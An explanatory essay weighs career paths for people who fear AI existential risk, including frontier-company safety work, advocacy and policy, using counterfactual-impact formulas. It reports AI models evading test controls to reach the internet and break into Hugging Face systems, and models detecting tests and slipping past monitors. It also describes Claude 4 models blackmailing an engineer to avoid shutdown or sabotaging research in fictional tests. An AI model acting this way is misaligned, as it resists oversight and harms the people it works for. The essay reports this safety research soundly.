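# How to act on the belief that AI poses an existential risk: company jobs, new companies, advocacy, policy work and outside research

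## The choice and how it arose

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world where people survive but never again decide anything important would also count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" roughly this meaning in 2002. In the 2000s, only a small circle of writers and researchers took the idea seriously. By late 2026 it had reached the US Senate, and people who believed it were responding in very different ways. Some took jobs at the companies that train the most capable models, some started rival companies, and others protested outside AI companies' offices.

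### The fear and the numbers

Catastrophe could come by two main routes. In misuse, people use a powerful AI system to harm others, for example by designing a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. In loss of control, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They argue in this review, which more than 100 experts helped produce, that a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them and a deployment that gives it the chance. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than anyone can check them.

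Insiders call a person's estimate of the odds "p(doom)", and estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. TechSpot (2026) quotes him as adding that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Individual estimates can also change a lot. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety,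 said in 2023 that his was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier (*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a set of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

Surveys of larger groups give lower estimates than the most alarmed individuals do, and the results depend heavily on who is asked. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the existential-risk field, the median probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is tiny rarely enter that field, so a high figure was to be expected. Among AI researchers in general, the median in 2023 was about 5% for something like extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey.

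For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts a different question in May and June 2026: how likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100? The median estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The question includes catastrophes short of extinction but excludes a future in which everyone survives and no human is in charge.

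These estimates are not measurements. Forecasters earn trust by predicting an observable event by a deadline and then waiting to see whether it happens. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone dies. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anybody who offers such a figure is making a wild guess. The estimates are poor evidence of the actual risk but better evidence of what the people who state them believe, and a person who sincerely believes the risk is 10% has a strong reason to change jobs.

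### From an action to an outcome

Someone deciding what job to move to can write down a theory of change, which is a chain of causes from what they do to the outcome they want. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Safety work is meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do, while capabilities work is meant to make them more powerful, whatever the effect on safety. The two overlap in practice, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some ways and also a better product.

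Take a researcher who finds a flaw in a model. The chain has five links, and any of them can fail.

1. The researcher finds the flaw, say that the model reports finishing tasks it has not finished. This fails if the flaw never shows up in testing, which is a live problem: Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.
2. The company decides to fix it. This fails if the fix would delay a launch and managers choose the launch.
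3. The fix works. This fails if training only hides the behaviour. Penalising a model for evading oversight can produce outputs that slip past the monitor and still miss the intended goal.
4. The fix carries over to a later, more capable model. This fails if the next model comes out of a different training method and the old remedy does nothing for it.
5. The safer model makes a catastrophe less likely. This fails if a rival's model, without the fix, causes the harm. It also fails, as far as the researcher's own contribution goes, if a colleague would have found the same flaw a month later.

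A long chain can be unlikely to hold even when every link is probable. If each of five links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain has about a 17% chance.

That is not a reason to give up, because the stakes are so large. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, his fellow medallist Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same calculation, an action that raised the probability by 0.1 percentage points would cause more than eight million deaths in expectation. The size of the stakes is therefore a reason to act, but it doesn't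 help a worried person decide which action to take.

### Five paths

Most of what people have tried falls under five headings.

- Safety work inside a frontier company aims to make the most capable models safer at the place where people build them, and to put someone who will object in the room when the company makes decisions.
- People who found a more careful competitor want a company at the frontier that takes the danger seriously, can study the strongest models at first hand, and pushes its rivals towards better practice.
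- Public advocacy, which runs from books to street protest, tries to make racing ahead politically costly, so that governments or companies slow down or stop.
- Policy organisations draft rules and supply governments with people who understand them, so that safety rests on something firmer than a company's goodwill.
- Research and evaluation from outside is supposed to yield methods, test results and warnings that no developer can shape or suppress.

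There are other ways to cut this up. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed four kinds of intervention in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security, which here means stopping the theft of powerful models. He sees these as separate plays. A little success at any of them helps a little, even if the others go badly, and for most people he thinks personal fit is a reasonable way to choose. (He also discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president.)

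If he is right, the decision resembles an ordinary career choice. Many of the people he was writing for disagree. They think some of the paths are useless or harmful, and that a person who picks the wrong one cancels out someone else's work on another.

### A small circle divides

Most people on these paths started in the same few places. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), hoping to hasten superintelligence. Within a few years he concluded that a superintelligence would be lethal by default, and the institute turned to the theory of how to make one safe.

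Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a hub of the movement that tries to work out by argument and evidence how to do the most good. Through this connection, effective altruism brought in donors and a steady supply of graduates who wanted advice on which career would do the most good.

Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, and the term p(doom) seems to have first appeared in a comment there in 2009. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before to build advanced AI, took questions from the site's readers. He thought advanced AI might well cause human extinction and guessed the odds at between 5% and 50%.

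In those years hardly anyone faced a difficult choice between paths. There were no powerful systems to test and few companies to join, and politicians were not interested. A worried person could write, work on theory, or fund people who did. The success of neural networks in the 2010s changed that. DeepMind, then OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, had founders who spoke of the danger, and worried people could now work for these companies or oppose them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public, and researchers at his institute began to study how governments might handle the technology. Organised protest came last, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

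Two public texts from 2023 show that people who agreed about the risk disagreed about what to do. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no specific action, and all three heads signed it, along with Hinton, Hendrycks and hundreds of others.

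### Why the choice is pressing now

By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and Axios counts its ability to speed up that research among the past year's striking advances. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that developers now also use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety work and oversight, and that people may struggle to verify the result.

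This is the start of the loop that worries Hubinger. According to TechSpot, he considers the risk from current models low but fears a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. Karnofsky thinks AI could go from roughly human ability to something far more capable in just a few months.

The fear became less abstract in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, found security specialists who regard such break-ins as a faster version of an old problem that good practice can contain. They may be right about the break-ins, but the loop is a separate problem, and it limits the time every theory of change has to work. A doctorate takes about five years, and a treaty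 often takes longer. A plan that takes that long is very valuable if the critical period comes in the 2040s, but may be worth nothing if it comes in 2029.

### Same fear, opposite actions

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier companies of gambling with people's lives. The same week, Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was correct but stayed at Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined OpenAI's board. Axios quotes Christiano as expecting a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. The three hold similar views of the danger, and people like them differ mostly in their beliefs about other things.

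The choice depends partly on how hard alignment is. Karnofsky finds it plausible that aligning AI of about human ability is trivial, and also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard". If alignment is easy or moderately hard, it matters a lot who is at the frontier and how careful they are, and a good researcher there might determine the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is far beyond anything current methods can solve. Someone who agrees with him would see a more careful company as another company building AI that will kill everyone, and would think the only useful thing to do is stop it.

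The choice also depends on how much time is left. With two or three years, a person has to use the institutions and models that already exist, which favours working where the models are built or raising the alarm at once. With fifteen, it makes sense to train researchers, build up expertise in government and wait for better theory. Answers to the February 2026 survey partly fitted this pattern. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of AI systems seizing control, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

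Another question is whether governments can act. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* grants that slower progress might be preferable but says the company must prepare for what it expects to happen. That reasoning holds only if no government will impose the slower pace. Tsimerman, by Gowers's account, thinks an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more good than mathematicians can, especially in the short term. He founded a mathematical institute anyway because he thinks the problem needs everyone's help.

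The evidence on whether governments will restrain AI developers is mixed. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models it had already released. So a government can act against a particular product, but holding back every developer in several rival countries for years would be much harder, and nobody has tried it.

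Two people who both put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 25% can end up with one working at an AI company and the other protesting against it, because the choice also depends on their beliefs about alignment, timelines and governments. Someone who thinks alignment is tractable, time is short and governments are slow will tend to join a frontier company or start one. Someone who thinks alignment is close to hopeless and governments can be persuaded will campaign.

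The path people choose must often shape these beliefs. Someone with a good job at a frontier company has a strong incentive to believe that alignment is tractable, and a campaigner has a similar incentive to believe that governments can be persuaded. Anthropic thinks AI progress will probably be fast and momentous, but acknowledges that its own work on AI may have biased this view.

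## Estimating what one person's choice changes

To compare these paths, a person has to estimate their counterfactual impact on each one, which is the difference between what happens if they take it and what would have happened otherwise. A surgeon may save a hundred lives a year, but if the hospital could have hired someone equally good, her counterfactual impact there is close to zero.

Part of a person's effect in a job would have occurred anyway, because someone else would have taken the role. That share is called replaceability. Jobs at AI companies have a second complication, acceleration, which is the added risk from making powerful AI arrive sooner, with less time to prepare. Even someone who does only safety work can add to this risk, because safety work can make a model more reliable, and the revenue from a more reliable model pays for a stronger one.

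### The formula

Suppose someone is considering a job at a frontier company. Let B be the amount by which the role's safety work lowers the probability of existential catastrophe, and C the amount by which its acceleration raises it. If this person turned the job down, a replacement would produce a share r_s of the safety benefit and a share r_c of the acceleration. Then:

net effect = (1 − r_s)B − (1 − r_c)C

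If the result is positive, taking the job lowers the risk. The two shares are separate because the replacement may be a different sort of person. If the company would otherwise hire an equally gifted engineer who doesn't care about catastrophe, r_c is close to 1 and r_s is low, so taking the job looks good. People who say "better me than someone else" have this case in mind.

But replaceability is a weaker excuse for taking a harmful job than people tend to think. Suppose the replacement would produce the same share of the safety benefit as of the harm, so that r_s = r_c = r. The formula becomes (1 − r)(B − C), and its sign depends only on whether B is bigger than C. A harmful job is still harmful when someone else would have taken it, though the applicant adds less harm. Replaceability turns a harmful job into a good one only if the replacement would speed up AI about as much as the applicant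 and do less for safety.

A positive result isn't enough to recommend the job either, because the job also has to beat the person's best alternative. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he might do more valuable work elsewhere. He was unsure about the move largely for this reason.

### A worked example

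The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a role makes powerful AI arrive one hour sooner, and each lost month (720 hours) adds one percentage point of existential risk. Then C is 0.01 divided by 720, about 0.000014, or one in 72,000. That is roughly 110,000 expected deaths by Gowers's method of counting lives.

If a replacement would have produced 90% of the acceleration (r_c = 0.9) and half of the safety benefit (r_s = 0.5), the acceleration attributable to the applicant drops to 0.0000014. Only half of B is attributable to them, so B must exceed about 0.0000028 for the job to do more good than harm. This is equivalent to one chance in 360,000 of being the difference between catastrophe and survival.

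| Change to the example | B must exceed | Relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000028 | 1 |
| The role brings AI a day nearer | 0.000067 | 24 times |
| Each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points | 0.00000028 | one tenth |
| r_c is 0.5 | 0.000014 | 5 times |
| r_c is 0.99 | 0.00000028 | one tenth |
| r_s is 0 | 0.0000014 | half |
| r_s is 0.9 | 0.000014 | 5 times |
| r_s is 0.99 | 0.00014 | 50 times |

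The answer is proportional to both the hours of acceleration and the harm assigned to a month of it, and either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The replaceability of the safety work hardly matters when it is low, since going from half-replaceable to irreplaceable only halves the bar, but it matters enormously near 1, where almost all the work would be done anyway. Joining a large team of people who would do the same work is therefore very different from being the only person there who would do it.

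LessWrong readers have debated a break-even calculation like this one. One reader, defending jobs at frontier companies, argued that if a company has even a 20% chance of aligning a superintelligence, a person who raised that to 20.01% would have accomplished something incredible. That increase of 0.0001 is about 36 times the break-even threshold in the example. An opponent supposed that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80% chance of solving the problem. He argued that the new recruit would do net harm if their work at the company shortened the time available and cut the nonprofits' chance by as little as 0.0025 percentage points.

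The figure is correct if either effort would be enough alone and the two succeed or fail independently. The company's extra 0.01 points help only when the nonprofits fail, which is 20% of the time, so they are worth 0.002 points. The nonprofits' loss of 0.0025 points matters only when the company fails, which is 80% of the time, so it also comes to 0.002 points. If losing a month lowers the nonprofits' chance of success by one percentage point, a loss of 0.0025 points corresponds to a delay of less than two hours.

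The first commenter thought nobody could realistically believe such odds. The calculation didn't settle anything, but it helped the two of them find what they really disagreed about. One expected successful alignment to look like ordinary machine-learning work, which companies do well, while the other thought the companies were only pretending to try.

### Why the inputs are guesses

B depends on every step from a researcher's finding to an averted catastrophe, and nobody can rerun history without that finding to compare the outcomes. If all goes well, nobody will know whether one person's fix prevented a catastrophe or whether the danger was ever as great as people feared.

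Replaceability is also hard to estimate, even though companies have other applicants, because nobody can observe the career that the next-choice applicant would have had in the job. A company with more money than good candidates may hire nobody instead, in which case both shares are zero. If there is a runner-up, she takes another job, perhaps at a rival, and what she does there is also a consequence of the applicant's choice. The same problem arises when estimating the effect of a whole company. Carlsmith feels worse about the present AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that the comparison may mislead, because he would also have to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

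To estimate how many hours one person accelerates AI progress, suppose that 5,000 people produce all the progress at the frontier in equal shares. A year has 8,760 hours, so each person accounts for about 1.75 hours of progress a year. A figure like one hour could come from this kind of calculation, but real contributions are very unequal. One good idea about training can save the whole field months, while many experiments save no time.

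The value of a month's delay also depends on when it comes. The writer Scott Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that delay lowers the risk from AI while the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulates. He thinks further delay would eventually do more harm than good, but only after decades. Delay helps only if it lasts until people can use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that computing power keeps accumulating during a slowdown. If the slowdown collapses, the race resumes with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and goes faster than before. A month gained now could therefore be worth much less than a month gained when researchers have access to a dangerous model and know what they would do with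 the time.

The inputs are so uncertain that a person can get nearly any answer, and someone with a job offer usually wants a particular one. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is a useful check. He writes that, to a first approximation, a recruit should expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so a typical recruit to a harmful institution does harm. He thinks people can be exceptions, but that they have to make the case for their own specific work and allow for bias.

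### How the ranking of paths shifts

The difficulty of alignment mostly affects B, which is largest when the problem is too hard for ordinary product testing to solve but not hopeless with current methods. Kokotajlo's view falls roughly in this range. He thinks alignment is probably solvable given about a decade and a lot of help from trustworthy AI systems, but certainly not in three months.

He also gives the end of 2028 as his median guess for when AI will completely take over AI research. If he's right, few working hours remain and using each one means giving up more, which raises C. Slow work also loses most of its B unless someone first secures more time.

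Buying time takes political will. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, set out Plans A to D in 2025 as a way of planning for different amounts of it. Kokotajlo's July 2026 version, from least will to most, runs like this:

- In Plan D, the default, companies race as fast as they can and put AI systems in charge of building their successors.
- In Plan C, the US slows down and adds safeguards, but only by the few months that it can afford without losing its lead over China.
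- In Plan B, it also tries to hold China back, possibly by sabotage, so that the lead lasts longer.
- In Plan A, the US and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives around 2040.

He adds a Plan S, which is to shut it all down.

Under Plan D, safety staff can't stop the company from training the next model, but they may get a little computing power and permission to apply safeguards that need few resources. *Ten people on the inside* argues that even ten thoughtful people in that position could substantially reduce the risk from a careless company. A replacement might not care about the danger, so r_s is low. Many more worried people will be outside such a company than inside it, and they can contribute most by doing research that the ten can use.

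Plan C favours having a careful company in the lead. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's roadmap for it, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises, assumes that the leader is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its managers are willing to spend several of those months on safety. That lead is then all the time available for safety work. Speeding up only the careful leader therefore helps, because it can later spend the time gained on safety, whereas speeding up every company loses time. Someone could do capabilities work at such a company for the sake of safety.

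However, progress spreads to competitors. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, and to the extent he's right, speeding up the leader also speeds up the rest of the field. Even under Plan C, Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome.

Plan B makes government and security work more valuable, and Plan A does the same for policy work and a rather neglected kind of engineering. Kokotajlo wants people who understand hardware to build devices that let one country check what another's data centres are doing. He wants policy people to work on tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting the share of computing power that companies may spend on research, perhaps to 20%. Alignment researchers still matter a great deal under Plan A, because the extra years are meant for solving alignment.

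People who are more pessimistic about alignment prioritize the ability to stop dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI governance research should mainly ensure that humanity can restrict such AI, or halt it completely, once the will to do so exists.

People choosing a job today don't know which plan the world will follow, and their choice can make one of the plans more likely. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe under it at about 15%. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the risk would otherwise be 50%. A campaigner whose work raised the chance of Plan A by one in 100,000 would then lower the risk by 0.0000035. To match that, the applicant in the worked example would need a B of about 0.00001, which is three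 to four times the break-even value. A company job can therefore pass the first test, by doing more good than harm, and still do less good than campaigning.

This depends heavily on whether a campaigner can change the odds by even that much. Someone who thinks governments will never act would put the figure at zero, which makes the company job the better choice.

### The objection from complicity

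Some people think that estimating what one person's choice changes is the wrong test. They think it is wrong for a person to help build something they believe may kill everyone, whatever the estimate. They argue that people who never agreed to a risk have a claim against anyone who imposes it on them, even if somebody else would have done the same.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs work and is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the post and advance the research faster. In the formula, r_c is then greater than 1, the second term changes sign, and George does good by working more slowly than his replacement would. By this calculation, he should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out an important consideration, that George has a special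 responsibility for what he himself does.

The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents powered by language models can become superintelligent on their own. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he is appalled that Anthropic's staff describe their product as a possible cause of extinction and go on building it. Jacob Coxon, who does fear that AI could cause extinction, attacked the usual defence that "it's happening anyway" when he resigned from the company. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he asked colleagues whether they should keep their heads down for that reason or call for different conditions.

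Carlsmith gives the fullest reply, though he first concedes most of the charge. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He doesn't believe cures and economic growth justify building superintelligence given what we know now. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else will otherwise build it.

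Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway, for two reasons. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm. Even if it doesn't, he thinks a particular person's work there can be both beneficial and morally permissible, and he gives Evan Hubinger as an example. He acknowledges that the second claim rests on a fairly strong intuition and doesn't try to work out the full argument. One commenter thought the essay made a complete case against working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion, and complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working for an international treaty instead. The treaty objection seems stronger to me, though it is about opportunity cost and would also apply to a job that was morally unobjectionable.

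Everyone in the race could use the same defence. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. One response is to act as one would want everyone in the same position to act, which here means holding back. Carlsmith answers that some racers apparently intend to keep racing whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back.

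The argument that "someone else will build it" works only if some company would keep building even if the others stopped. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A company that raced purely out of that fear would stop if the others did. If every serious contender were like that, the argument would be false for all of them, and they would need an agreement to stop together.

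Another reply appeals to what the employees believe. A man who does capabilities work at Anthropic has written that he does it because he thinks it lowers existential risk on balance, though he sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. He thinks similar work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world. Still, he thinks taking such a job usually breaks no moral rule, because the people who take it don't believe it does the harm their critics expect.

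His critics answer that a sincere belief doesn't remove responsibility, especially for people who have heard the arguments and whose own chief executives acknowledge the danger. His estimate doesn't clearly justify the work either. With a 75% chance of doing good and a 25% chance of doing harm, the work is worth doing in expectation only if the harm would be less than three times as large as the good, which is far from certain when the possible harm is immense. Still, he has stated the odds that he is wrong, which few people on any of these paths do.

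The charge also applies more strongly to some jobs than to others. Someone who makes models more powerful seems clearly to be helping to build them. Someone helps much less if they test models for dangerous behaviour, publish the results and are free to oppose a launch, although their presence may still give the company an unearned reputation for safety. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to limit that effect, by making clear how little of Anthropic's conduct he was endorsing.

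Although Greenblatt and Larsen write plans for AI companies, they consider whether a responsible leading company should stop making its models more capable, let its rivals overtake it, and give them its safety research. They doubt any chief executive would agree. But they find it quite plausible that people will look back on this as the obviously moral choice, just as it was right to refuse to take part in the Holocaust even though others would have replaced the objectors. They also warn that a company has a selfish reason to believe its rivals would make poor use of the research.

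I don't think the complicity argument rules out every job at a frontier company, but it does put a condition on the most common excuse, that others would build dangerous AI anyway. People who build it only for that reason should want to make it impossible for the others to do so. Carlsmith accepts this. He supports coordinated and enforced limits that would bind Anthropic too, and says that a time may come when the company should drop out of the race alone, though he wishes he were more confident that it would.

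## Doing safety work inside a frontier company

Someone in a safety job at a frontier company can lower the risk by doing research that needs unreleased models and a lot of computing power, getting safeguards into products, or influencing decisions such as whether to delay a release. All three require things that the company controls and can withdraw, so how much the work lowers the risk depends on the particular company and job.

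The nonprofit career adviser 80,000 Hours reached a similar view in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), after three surveys of experts and a substantial revision in 2024. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks some of these jobs are among the best anyone can do about AI risk, and that they provide skills and connections that are hard to get elsewhere. But it thinks others might be extremely harmful, that money and colleagues can distort people's judgement of the danger, and that it is stressful for people to keep asking whether their job does harm.

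The review recommends alignment research, governance, work on the rules for releasing models safely, and information security. It warns against making models larger or more efficient, and against sales, marketing, fundraising and most other business roles, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed. Even at an irresponsible company, security work probably helps, but communications work certainly doesn't. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies nudging candidates for safety roles towards other jobs, so applicants have reason to check what they are being hired for.

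It gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

### Research that needs inside access

Outsiders can test a finished model, but they usually can't see how its developer trained it or rerun the training with one change. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) could do both at Anthropic for *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to explain why the company's Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes did terrible things to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

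Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. The researchers concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. They think that without relevant training it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

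They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on various datasets and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Tokens in the table are the word fragments that models process.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
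| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data hardly resembled the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that did resemble them, and the model trained on it also did better in a broader audit. The audit matters because training a model on near-copies of a test can make the test useless. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved in situations far from its training, and did so far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods.

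An outsider could have tried the advice data on an open model, but tracing the failure to a gap in Anthropic's training took inside knowledge, and only Anthropic could put the remedy into the next Claude. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. For this one flaw, most of the steps from a finding to a lower risk of catastrophe seem to have happened: researchers found the flaw, the company chose to fix it, and the fix worked and carried over to later models.

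These methods haven't been proven to make a catastrophe less likely. Kutasov and colleagues write that models aren't yet capable enough for a flaw like this to be catastrophic. The researchers don't know whether the methods will keep working as models improve. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and can't fully explain their results. The methods also don't stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

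A result like this helps other companies only if the researchers who found it can publish it. Anthropic published this one, but companies don't always allow publication. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, says he left Google DeepMind after seven years because its leaders had made it much harder to get research papers approved. He studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave, and he thinks research on such flaws should be open by default.

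Research can also fail for lack of computing power. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, over four years. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike would try to solve the core technical problems in that time. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, then use an enormous amount of computing power to run it at scale.

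OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had by July 2023. About six people familiar with the team all told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got anything close to that. The team had to rely on the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company acquired more chips.

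Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had been there from the start. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Leike had joined because he thought OpenAI was the best place to do this research, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. In his parting message, which Goldman (2024) quotes, he told the remaining staff he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

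OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, did answer Leike. They defended relying more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. Testing can catch flaws in the next release, but the Superalignment team existed to prepare for dangers that current models might not show.

By 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and was one of Kutasov's co-authors, so he did find another company where he could do alignment research. Someone considering a similar job could ask how many chips the team will get, when, and who can take them away. The answers matter more than they did in 2023 because AI agents now do much of the research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work, so a safety team without computing power now lacks AI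 labour as well as the ability to run experiments.

### Safeguards that also sell

A safeguard protects users only if the company puts it into the product. When a safeguard costs money or makes a model refuse work that customers want, managers have a reason to leave it out. They readily adopt safeguards that make the product better, but those can also speed up AI development. People worried about existential risk have argued for years about whether one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did more harm than good.

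A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't make it helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare its answers and choose the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, as a step towards aligning much more powerful systems. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022.

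In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He writes that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He argues that until somebody did it, researchers struggled to make progress on the problems that come next, such as how people can judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, or how to catch a model that behaves well only until it can get away with something worse. Some later proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other, build directly on RLHF.

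He also thought the harm was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as its commercial value grew. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI up to 2020 had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's impact to its convenient chat window and to the public not having noticed how good the models had become.

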